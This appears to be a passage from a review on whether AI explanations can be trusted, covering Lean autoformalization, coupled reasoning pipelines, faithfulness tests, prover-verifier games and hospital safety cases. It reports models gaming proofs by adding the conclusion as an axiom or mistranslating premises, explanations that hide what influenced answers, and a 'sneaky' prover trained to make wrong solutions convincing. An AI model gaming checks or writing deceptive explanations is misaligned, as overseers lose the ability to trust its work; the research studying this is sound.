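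*Beyond Compilation* (2026) directly measures how faithfully AI systems translate mathematical statements into Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check. For one system, 87.2% of translations compiled, meaning that Lean accepted them as well-formed, but only 57.7% of all translations both compiled and had the right meaning according to an AI judge. The judge agreed with people 91.5% of the time. According to human labels, real translation errors accounted for 23.8 of the 29.5 percentage points between the two figures. Across eight systems, the gap ranged from 1.3 to 29.5 points. Letting the system revise its work after Lean's error messages helped most, but nearly half of the additional statements that compiled still had the wrong meaning.

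Newer models seem to make fewer translation errors. When GPT-5.2 judged translations by two models released after it, only 4 of its 54 rejections turned out to involve real errors. People make translation errors too. *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (2025) found statements in a standard test set that leave out part of the problem or add a helpful assumption, and a model that proves the easier version gets full credit.

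A model could exploit this freedom by mistranslating a problem until a proof succeeds. *Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut, 2026) tested GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 for this on 303 logic problems in English. It found no systematic gaming when a model produced both the translation and the proof in one pass. Even when told which answer to prove, the models often reported failure instead of forcing a proof.

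Splitting the work into two stages did not remove the problem. The first stage translated the premises into axioms, and the second was supposed to prove the conclusion without changing them. GPT-5 added axioms in 107 of 909 runs. Kim and colleagues classified 105 of these additions, and in 59 the new axiom was the conclusion itself, the logical equivalent of "royce = 280". The second stage could also read the original English, so the pipeline wasn't coupled. The added axioms are easy to detect by comparing the axioms before and after the second stage.

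DeepSeek-R1's mistakes were harder to find because they were already in the first stage. In one problem, a premise is that the United States won the most medals in Tokyo, and the conclusion is that it won the most at the last summer Olympics. DeepSeek-R1 translated both as the same formula, which made the proof trivial, as it had noted in its reasoning. Nothing changed between the stages, and the AI judge also missed the problem.

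Forbidding every addition would be too strict. *Empowering LLMs with Logical Reasoning* (2025) gives the example of a rule that a person who reads a book gains knowledge, and the statement that Harry read *Walden*. A solver can't conclude that Harry gained knowledge unless the translation adds that Harry is a person and *Walden* is a book. Of GPT-5's 105 additions, 17 were general knowledge of this sort, so a reviewer would have to judge each addition.

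### Checking a program against its source text

Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett (2026), in *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, propose a check that needs no correct translation to compare with:

1. A language model translates a rule into a formula.
2. It translates the formula back into English, without the original rule.
3. It translates this new English text into a second formula.
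4. A solver searches for a situation in which the two formulas differ. If none exists, the rule passes.

They tried this on 227 rules from Texas traffic and wildlife law, using Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2. Between 44.7% and 67.1% of the rules passed at first. When a rule failed, a language model identified the faulty step and the system redid it. The best combination, in which Claude found the faults in GPT-5.2's translations, raised the pass rates to 90.7% for traffic rules and 94.7% for wildlife rules.

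A serious weakness of the check is that it can pass a wrong formula. Suppose the first step wrongly produces (rob + 40) × 2. An accurate translation back into English says to add 40 minutes to Rob's time and double the result, and an accurate third step returns the same formula, so the rule passes. The method therefore detects unstable translations better than clear but wrong ones, and Amrollahi and colleagues accept that passing doesn't guarantee correctness.

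Comparing the new English text with the original can catch such errors. A small language model made this comparison and classed about 16% of the rules that passed, and about 29% of those that failed, as having drifted, meaning that the two texts contradicted each other or seemed unrelated. These estimates are rough because the model often handles legal wording poorly. A person trained in formal methods also judged 25 of Claude's translations and found that 13 of the 14 that had passed were faithful, compared with 8 of the 11 that had failed. Translations that passed were again more often faithful, but the sample is too small to show that passing makes much difference.

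Another option is to have two different models translate the text independently, as *HyperLogic* (2026) does for a set of Chinese logic problems. Both models can still mistranslate a sentence in the same way, so people also review the translations.

### Coupling each step separately

Many questions don't translate well into programs. Creswell and Shanahan (2022), in *Faithful Reasoning Using Large Language Models*, keep the reasoning in ordinary sentences but couple each step. Their system starts with a question and a list of statements, and then repeats three operations:

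1. Selection: one model reads the question and the list, and picks statements by their labels, such as "sent 3".
2. Inference: a second model reads only the selected statements and writes what follows from them.
3. Halting: a third model decides whether this conclusion is enough to answer the question. If it isn't, the conclusion joins the list and the process repeats. If it is, the model picks the answer option closest to the conclusion, without rereading the question.

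In one example, the system combines the statements that a runway is a kind of pathway for airplanes and that airports have runways. It then adds the statement that more pathways usually mean less congestion, and concludes that an airport can reduce congestion by building more runways.

Several features make it harder for the selection model to determine the answer by itself. It can only select existing statements, so it can't write the answer into the text or invent a fact to support it. The inference model isn't given the question, so it can't answer it directly. Creswell and Shanahan also train each model separately on worked proofs and never reward the whole system for correct answers, so training doesn't reward the models for passing the answer in a private code. The system answered 88.1% of a set of logic problems correctly and 78.1% of a set of school science questions.

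The selection model could still work out the answer first and then pick statements that lead to it, as the selector did with "disappointed" in the film review. This can do only limited harm in strict deduction, where true statements and valid inferences guarantee a true conclusion no matter what the selector left out. But in the airport example, more pathways only "usually" reduce congestion. If the list also said that all of this airport's delays came from its single security gate, leaving that out would change the answer.

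Two other parts of the system also read the question. The halting model decides when to stop, and a fourth model ranks unfinished chains of reasoning so the system can pursue the most promising ones. Either could favour a particular answer for reasons that don't appear in the chain. The inference model is also a neural network and not a solver, so it can draw conclusions that don't follow. Creswell and Shanahan guarantee valid reasoning only on the assumption that each conclusion the inference model draws does follow.

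*Entailer* (Tafjord, Dalvi Mishra and Clark, 2022) openly works in the opposite direction, from answer to explanation. For each possible answer, the system generates premises that would support it, then has the same model judge whether the premises are true and the inference is valid. It chooses the answer with the best-scoring chain. The generation step can produce support for almost any answer. Given the claim that a rabbit has six legs, it produced the premises that rabbits are animals and that animals have six legs. The final choice therefore depends on the model's own judgement of its premises.

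When the architecture doesn't force a step to depend only on its stated inputs, researchers can still test whether it does. Cohen and Cohen (2024), in *Watch Your Steps*, had a language model write its reasoning as a series of named steps, each with labelled inputs and an output. This let them run a step on its own to check whether its behaviour depended on anything else in the text. Most steps passed. But some final answers were wrong even though every step was right, because the model had put together the wrong sequence of steps.

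## What a reviewer can conclude from a coupled explanation

Cohen and Cohen found that checking every step of an explanation doesn't always reveal a wrong answer. This is a problem for anyone who has to accept or reject a system's recommendations after reading its explanations.

Suppose a nurse reviews the urgency ratings that a coupled system gives to hospital letters. This time, the first stage writes its own sentence instead of quoting one. For one letter it writes "The patient's chest pain began yesterday", and the second stage reads only that sentence and answers "urgent". The nurse might draw four conclusions:

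1. Nothing else in the letter reached the second stage directly.
2. The sentence, in its ordinary meaning, is a good reason to rate the letter as urgent.
3. The first stage wrote the sentence because of the chest pain, and not because of, say, which clinic sent the letter.
4. If the sentence had been flawed, the rating would more likely have been wrong.

Coupling guarantees only that nothing except the explanation reached the second stage directly. To rely on even that, a reviewer needs evidence that the program has no bypass and that the nurse's screen shows everything the second stage reads.

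### Whether the explanation supports the answer

A tester can check whether explanations support their answers by showing people the explanations alone and asking which answer each one favours. The tester should first remove any statement of the answer, because an explanation that only said "This letter is urgent" would otherwise pass.

This test shows what the sentence means to people, but the second stage may respond to something else in it. The tester can therefore change the meaning while keeping most of the wording ("The patient's chest pain began ten years ago"), or reword the sentence without changing its meaning. Coupling makes these tests easier to interpret, because the second stage can't recover the original facts from the letter. Giving the explanation to a model that took no part in the training also helps rule out a private code.

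Herrewijnen and colleagues suggest that people treat a language model's explanations as arguments to evaluate critically rather than as accounts of how the model decided. A nurse who follows this advice needs to know only whether the reasons are true and good, but that still requires checking the sentence against the letter. If the letter also says that the patient pulled a muscle at the gym yesterday, the rating may be wrong even though the sentence is true.

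### Whether it reveals why the explainer wrote it

To get evidence about the explainer's reasons, a reviewer has to change the input and run the explainer again. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) added to multiple-choice questions a sentence saying, for example, that an expert had chosen a particular wrong option. This made four language models 64 to 68 percentage points more likely to give that answer. When the models explained their answers, three attributed the answer to the added sentence in at most 1.8% of cases, and the fourth in 6.4%. These systems were not coupled, because the models wrote their explanations after answering, but such a sentence can influence a coupled explainer too.

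Training can make models disclose more of what influences their answers. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* describes rewarding a model for mentioning an inserted phrase if the phrase changed its answer, and for leaving the phrase out otherwise. In its experiments, the correlation between a phrase's influence on the answer and whether the model mentioned it rose from near zero to as much as 0.664. However, models trained on random inserted words improved little or not at all when the insertion was a user's opinion. A reviewer would therefore have some reason to trust what such a model discloses about the kinds of influence it was trained on, but much less for other kinds.

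Looking inside the model may not replace these experiments. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) had an AI agent investigate surprising behaviour by editing prompts and rerunning the model. One explanation was that misleading parameter names had caused a coding error, which implies that renaming the parameters should prevent it. The researchers then asked other agents to predict which edits would change a model's behaviour. Agents with tools for reading the model's activations did no better than agents that read only the transcript. The behaviours were mostly simple, so the tools might do better on complex ones, but Karvonen and colleagues advise treating causal claims based on the tools as only suggestive.

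### Predicting answers to related questions

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* applies its prediction test to 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Each model answered questions, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and explained its answers. Five predictor models then guessed its answer to a similar question that differed in one or two details, first without the explanation and then with it. If a₀ and a₁ are the predictors' accuracies without and with the explanation, the score is

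(a₁ − a₀) / (1 − a₀),

or the share of the predictors' errors that the explanation removes. For example, an increase from 70% to 79% scores 30%.

All 18 models scored between 11% and 37%. Scores varied by topic, averaging 6.0% on moral dilemmas and 42.8% on diabetes.

Much of this benefit doesn't depend on the model having special knowledge of itself. When the experimenters swapped in explanations from a different model that had given the same answer, the score fell by only 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points (from 35.9% to 31.7% for the GPT-5 family). The drop suggests that models do know something about their own decisions.

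The study also found that 5% to 15% of the explanations were "egregiously misleading", meaning they led all five predictors to a wrong prediction. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue straight and kill four men rather than swerve and kill four women. It explained that it would not take active measures. When the experimenters swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve, which again killed the men.

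None of these systems was coupled. The models gave their answers and explanations in random order, so many of the explanations came after the answer. Coupling alone would not make the predictions easier, because the explainer writes a new explanation for each question. A coupled model could have written "take no active measures" for the first dilemma and "protect the people on the road ahead" for the second, and followed both. An observer would still need to know how the explainer chooses between the two principles.

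The score is also an average, and *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* itself warns that an average may not give enough assurance where safety depends on the worst case.

### When a flaw is a warning

Reviewers may not need to know the explainer's reasons if flawed explanations reliably come with wrong answers. In an invented example, two systems each give 1,000 answers and get 100 wrong. Reviewers look for flaws in the explanations without knowing which answers are wrong.

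| | Wrong answers with a flaw | Right answers with a flaw | Chance of error if reviewers find a flaw | Chance of error if they find none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 60 of 100 | 90 of 900 | 60 / 150 = 40% | 40 / 850 = 4.7% |
| System B | 10 of 100 | 90 of 900 | 10 / 100 = 10% | 90 / 900 = 10% |

With system A, reviewers who reject every answer with a flawed explanation cut the error rate among accepted answers from 10% to 4.7%. With system B, they reject 100 answers without lowering the error rate.

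The coupling guarantee can hold equally well for two systems that produce their explanations differently. System A's explainer might work out each answer as it writes, so a mistake in the text usually leads to a wrong answer. System B's explainer might choose the answer first, write an argument for it, and state the answer in the last line, which is the only line that affects the answerer. Mistakes in System B's argument are then just as common when the answer is right as when it is wrong.

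The difference comes from how much more often reviewers find flaws in wrong cases than in right ones. Before a reviewer reads an explanation, the odds that the answer is wrong are 1 to 9, or a 10% chance. In system A, a flaw is six times as common among wrong answers (60%) as among right ones (10%), so finding one raises the odds to 6 to 9, or a 40% chance. In system B, flaws are equally common in both groups, so finding one doesn't change the odds. A flaw could even be evidence that the answer is right. If an explainer took more care over weak cases, and reviewers found flaws in only 5 of the 100 wrong answers but in 10% of the right ones, finding a flaw would lower the chance of error to 5.3%.

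Explanations often contain flaws even when the answer is right. About a third of the coupled e-SNLI pipeline's right answers had flawed explanations. If a system with that same rate were wrong 10% of the time, and every wrong answer also had a flawed explanation, an answer with a flawed explanation would have only about a 25% chance of being wrong. *Digital Socrates* (2023) similarly reports that people's ratings of explanations varied greatly among right answers and among wrong ones.

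### Training wrong answers to look wrong

Some researchers have tried to create the link through training. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) first showed how it can disappear. They trained a model from the GPT-4 family on school mathematics, rewarding it only for correct answers. Its solutions became long and hard to follow, and contractors who had 45 seconds to check each one became slower and less accurate.

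Their remedy uses a large model, the prover, which writes solutions, and a much smaller one, the verifier, which scores them. Each round of training has two steps:

1. The verifier learns to tell right solutions from wrong ones, using examples from earlier rounds.
2. The prover practises two roles. In the "helpful" role, it earns a reward for right solutions that convince the verifier. In the "sneaky" role, it earns a reward for wrong solutions that convince the verifier.

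The prover and verifier are meant to meet two conditions. Completeness means that the helpful prover is always right and the verifier always accepts its solutions. Soundness means that the verifier rejects every wrong solution that any prover of the same kind could write. Kirchner and colleagues prove that these conditions hold exactly when the game reaches an equilibrium in which the verifier commits to its strategy first and the prover gives its best reply. The proof assumes that the prover can be any fixed rule for turning problems into solutions. Real language models are more limited and partly random, and training is not guaranteed to find the equilibrium.

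Over successive rounds, the helpful prover solved more problems and the contractors became better at judging its solutions. The sneaky prover developed subtler mistakes, and the contractors became worse at spotting them, although this result comes from a pilot study with design flaws. Looking for flaws in an explanation therefore became a better way to judge the answer when the system was trying to be right, but a worse way when it was trying to deceive, and a reviewer may not know which it was doing.

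The size of the verifier also mattered. When it had one ten-thousandth of the prover's computing power, training became unstable and the solutions were hard to read. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that a verifier may be too weak to check some provers, though they can't rule out poor settings as the cause. The same could be true of people. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) points to one way this can happen. Each part of a text can make sense while the text skips a step that only a stronger model could supply.

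Making solutions easy to check also reduced accuracy to about 60%, compared with about 80% for a model trained only on correctness. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, avoid this loss by first training a solver to get the right answer, then having a translator rewrite its solution to make it easier to check. A sneaky translator, which knows the right answer, practises writing convincing solutions for wrong answers.

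Kim and Lee also redefine completeness so that the verifier must accept right solutions but the solver may sometimes be wrong. A system that met both this definition and soundness would be ideal for a reviewer, who would find flaws in all 100 wrong cases and none of the 900 right ones. In their experiment with small models, the translated solutions were right 56.9% of the time, compared with 57.0% for the solver alone and 22.3% for a version of the original game. The prover in that version couldn't reason before writing its proof, which may partly explain the low score. Kim and Lee did not test whether people found the translations easier to check.

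Kim and Lee call the translator "faithful" if it keeps the solver's answer, which it did 99.8% of the time, even if it doesn't keep the solver's reasoning. Because the explanation comes after the answer, the coupling guarantee doesn't apply. Kirchner and colleagues likewise say that legibility doesn't depend on how the prover reasoned. A system can therefore have a strong link between flaws and errors without being coupled, and system B is coupled without having that link.

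### How well people find the flaws

The link also depends on reviewers noticing the flaws. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) showed each of 800 people one AI judgment about whether a pictured situation was morally acceptable. They planted a flaw in most of the accompanying explanations and asked each person whether the reasoning contained an error.

| Planted flaw | Readers who reported an error |
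|---|---|
| None | 15.5% |
| Missing step | 39.4% |
| Contradiction | 69.0% |
| Invented detail | 66.3% |

Suppose these rates held for a system that gives wrong answers in 100 of 1,000 cases, and that every wrong answer's explanation is missing a step while the other explanations have no flaws. Reviewers would report errors in about 39 of the wrong cases and 140 of the right ones, so an answer with a reported error would have a 22% chance of being wrong. If the flaws were contradictions instead, the chance would be 33%. Both figures are optimistic, because real flaws don't correspond this closely to wrong answers.

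Missing steps were the hardest flaw to detect and the most common one in the unedited reasoning of six models. This is a particular problem for coupled systems, because the explainer controls what is left out and the reviewer may see only what remains.

Confident wording reduced readers' odds of reporting an error by about 39%, without making them agree more with the judgment. Readers who agreed with the judgment were also less likely to report errors, which Park and colleagues interpret as a lack of scrutiny. But readers answered the question about errors before the one about agreement, so finding an error may have made them disagree.

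In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) tested whether explanations help people who can't easily solve the problem themselves. High-school graduates judged answers to difficult science and mathematics problems, and half the answers were wrong. There were five groups of 25 people, and each person judged eight answers.

| What people saw with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
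|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| The model's reasoning text | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| A summary of that text | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| An argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that only the arguments for and against really helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. The evidence is thin. People who saw the reasoning text were correct just as often overall (60.4%) as people who saw the arguments, because they accepted more right answers. Each group also judged only about 100 wrong answers, so chance could easily produce a gap of seven percentage points. The arguments for and against may still be the best choice where accepting a wrong answer does the most harm.

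People were poor judges of which explanations showed how the system had reached its answer. They rated 83.0% of the one-sided arguments as helpful for understanding this, compared with 56.5% of the actual reasoning texts, even though a different model had written the arguments after the system had answered.

In past studies, adding explanations to AI advice improved people's decisions only slightly. Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, combined results from 27 articles. AI advice with explanations improved decisions by 0.52 standard deviations compared with no AI advice. Compared with AI advice alone, it improved them by only 0.09, and by a statistically insignificant 0.05 in the studies with the lowest risk of bias. Most of these explanations came from post-hoc methods, so the result doesn't directly measure the benefit of coupled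 explanations.

The average may be small partly because many explanations give people little information they couldn't see for themselves. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalyses two earlier experiments and finds that explanations reliably helped people detect deceptive texts, but hardly helped them judge whether a text was positive or negative. In the sentiment task, the explanations contained little useful information that people lacked.

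### The guarantee in a safety argument

Engineers in fields such as nuclear power write a document called a safety case to explain why they consider a system safe. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), which discusses safety cases for advanced AI, quotes a standard definition that begins "a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence". In one common format, described in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (2021), a main claim rests on smaller claims, each with its own argument and evidence. The coupling guarantee could be one of those smaller claims.

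Suppose the hospital wants to show that at most 5% of the urgency ratings its nurses accept are wrong. Its argument might have these premises:

1. The second stage reads only the sentence that the nurse sees. The evidence is the program's design and a search for bypasses.
2. The second stage responds to the ordinary meaning of the sentence. The evidence is tests that change its meaning or wording.
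3. At most 10% of ratings are wrong before review. The evidence is a sample of recent letters that doctors have checked.
4. Nurses reject at least 60% of the wrong ratings and at most 10% of the right ones. The evidence is a trial under normal working conditions.
5. These rates will last. The evidence is continued monitoring, with a new trial whenever the system or the mix of letters changes.

Let e be the share of ratings that are wrong before review, h the share of wrong ratings that nurses reject, and f the share of right ratings that they reject. The error rate among accepted ratings is then

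e(1 − h) / [e(1 − h) + (1 − e)(1 − f)].

With e = 10%, h = 60% and f = 10%, this gives 4.7%, just under the target. If a new kind of letter doubled the system's error rate to 20%, the result would rise to 10%, even if the nurses did equally well. It would also rise to 10% if the system's error rate stayed at 10% and the nurses caught only 10% of the wrong ratings.

The coupling guarantee doesn't appear in this formula, and the hospital could reach its target with a system that isn't coupled. The guarantee helps elsewhere in the argument by letting testers study the second stage by itself and letting investigators rerun that stage on the recorded sentence after an accident. If a nurse corrects the sentence, the second stage can't use the letter to override the correction. If the hospital's main claim were instead that ratings never depend on a patient's ethnicity, it would need a non-use certificate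 that also covers the first stage.

The hospital has to test the nurses on a fairly large number of ratings. If they rejected 60 of 100 wrong ratings, the true share of wrong ratings they reject could plausibly be anywhere from 50% to 70%, and the error rate among accepted ratings anywhere from 3.6% to 5.8%. The hospital would have to check about 1,000 ratings to find those 100 wrong ones, and even then it couldn't be confident of meeting its target.

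A trial on ordinary mistakes also provides little evidence about a system that tries to get wrong answers accepted. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) endorses the cautious practice of assuming that an AI system is misaligned, meaning that its goals conflict with those of its developers. Under that assumption, testers would have to measure how often reviewers catch explanations written to deceive them, such as those from an explainer trained like the sneaky prover. Good results would still apply only to the kinds of deception the testers managed to produce.

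All these measurements need cases where somebody knows the right answer. A hospital can wait to see what happens to its patients, and Kirchner and colleagues used mathematics problems with known solutions. If no person can check an AI system's advice, its developers have to argue that reviewers would catch mistakes in it as often as they do on easier questions. The experiments with very small verifiers give some reason to doubt that they would.
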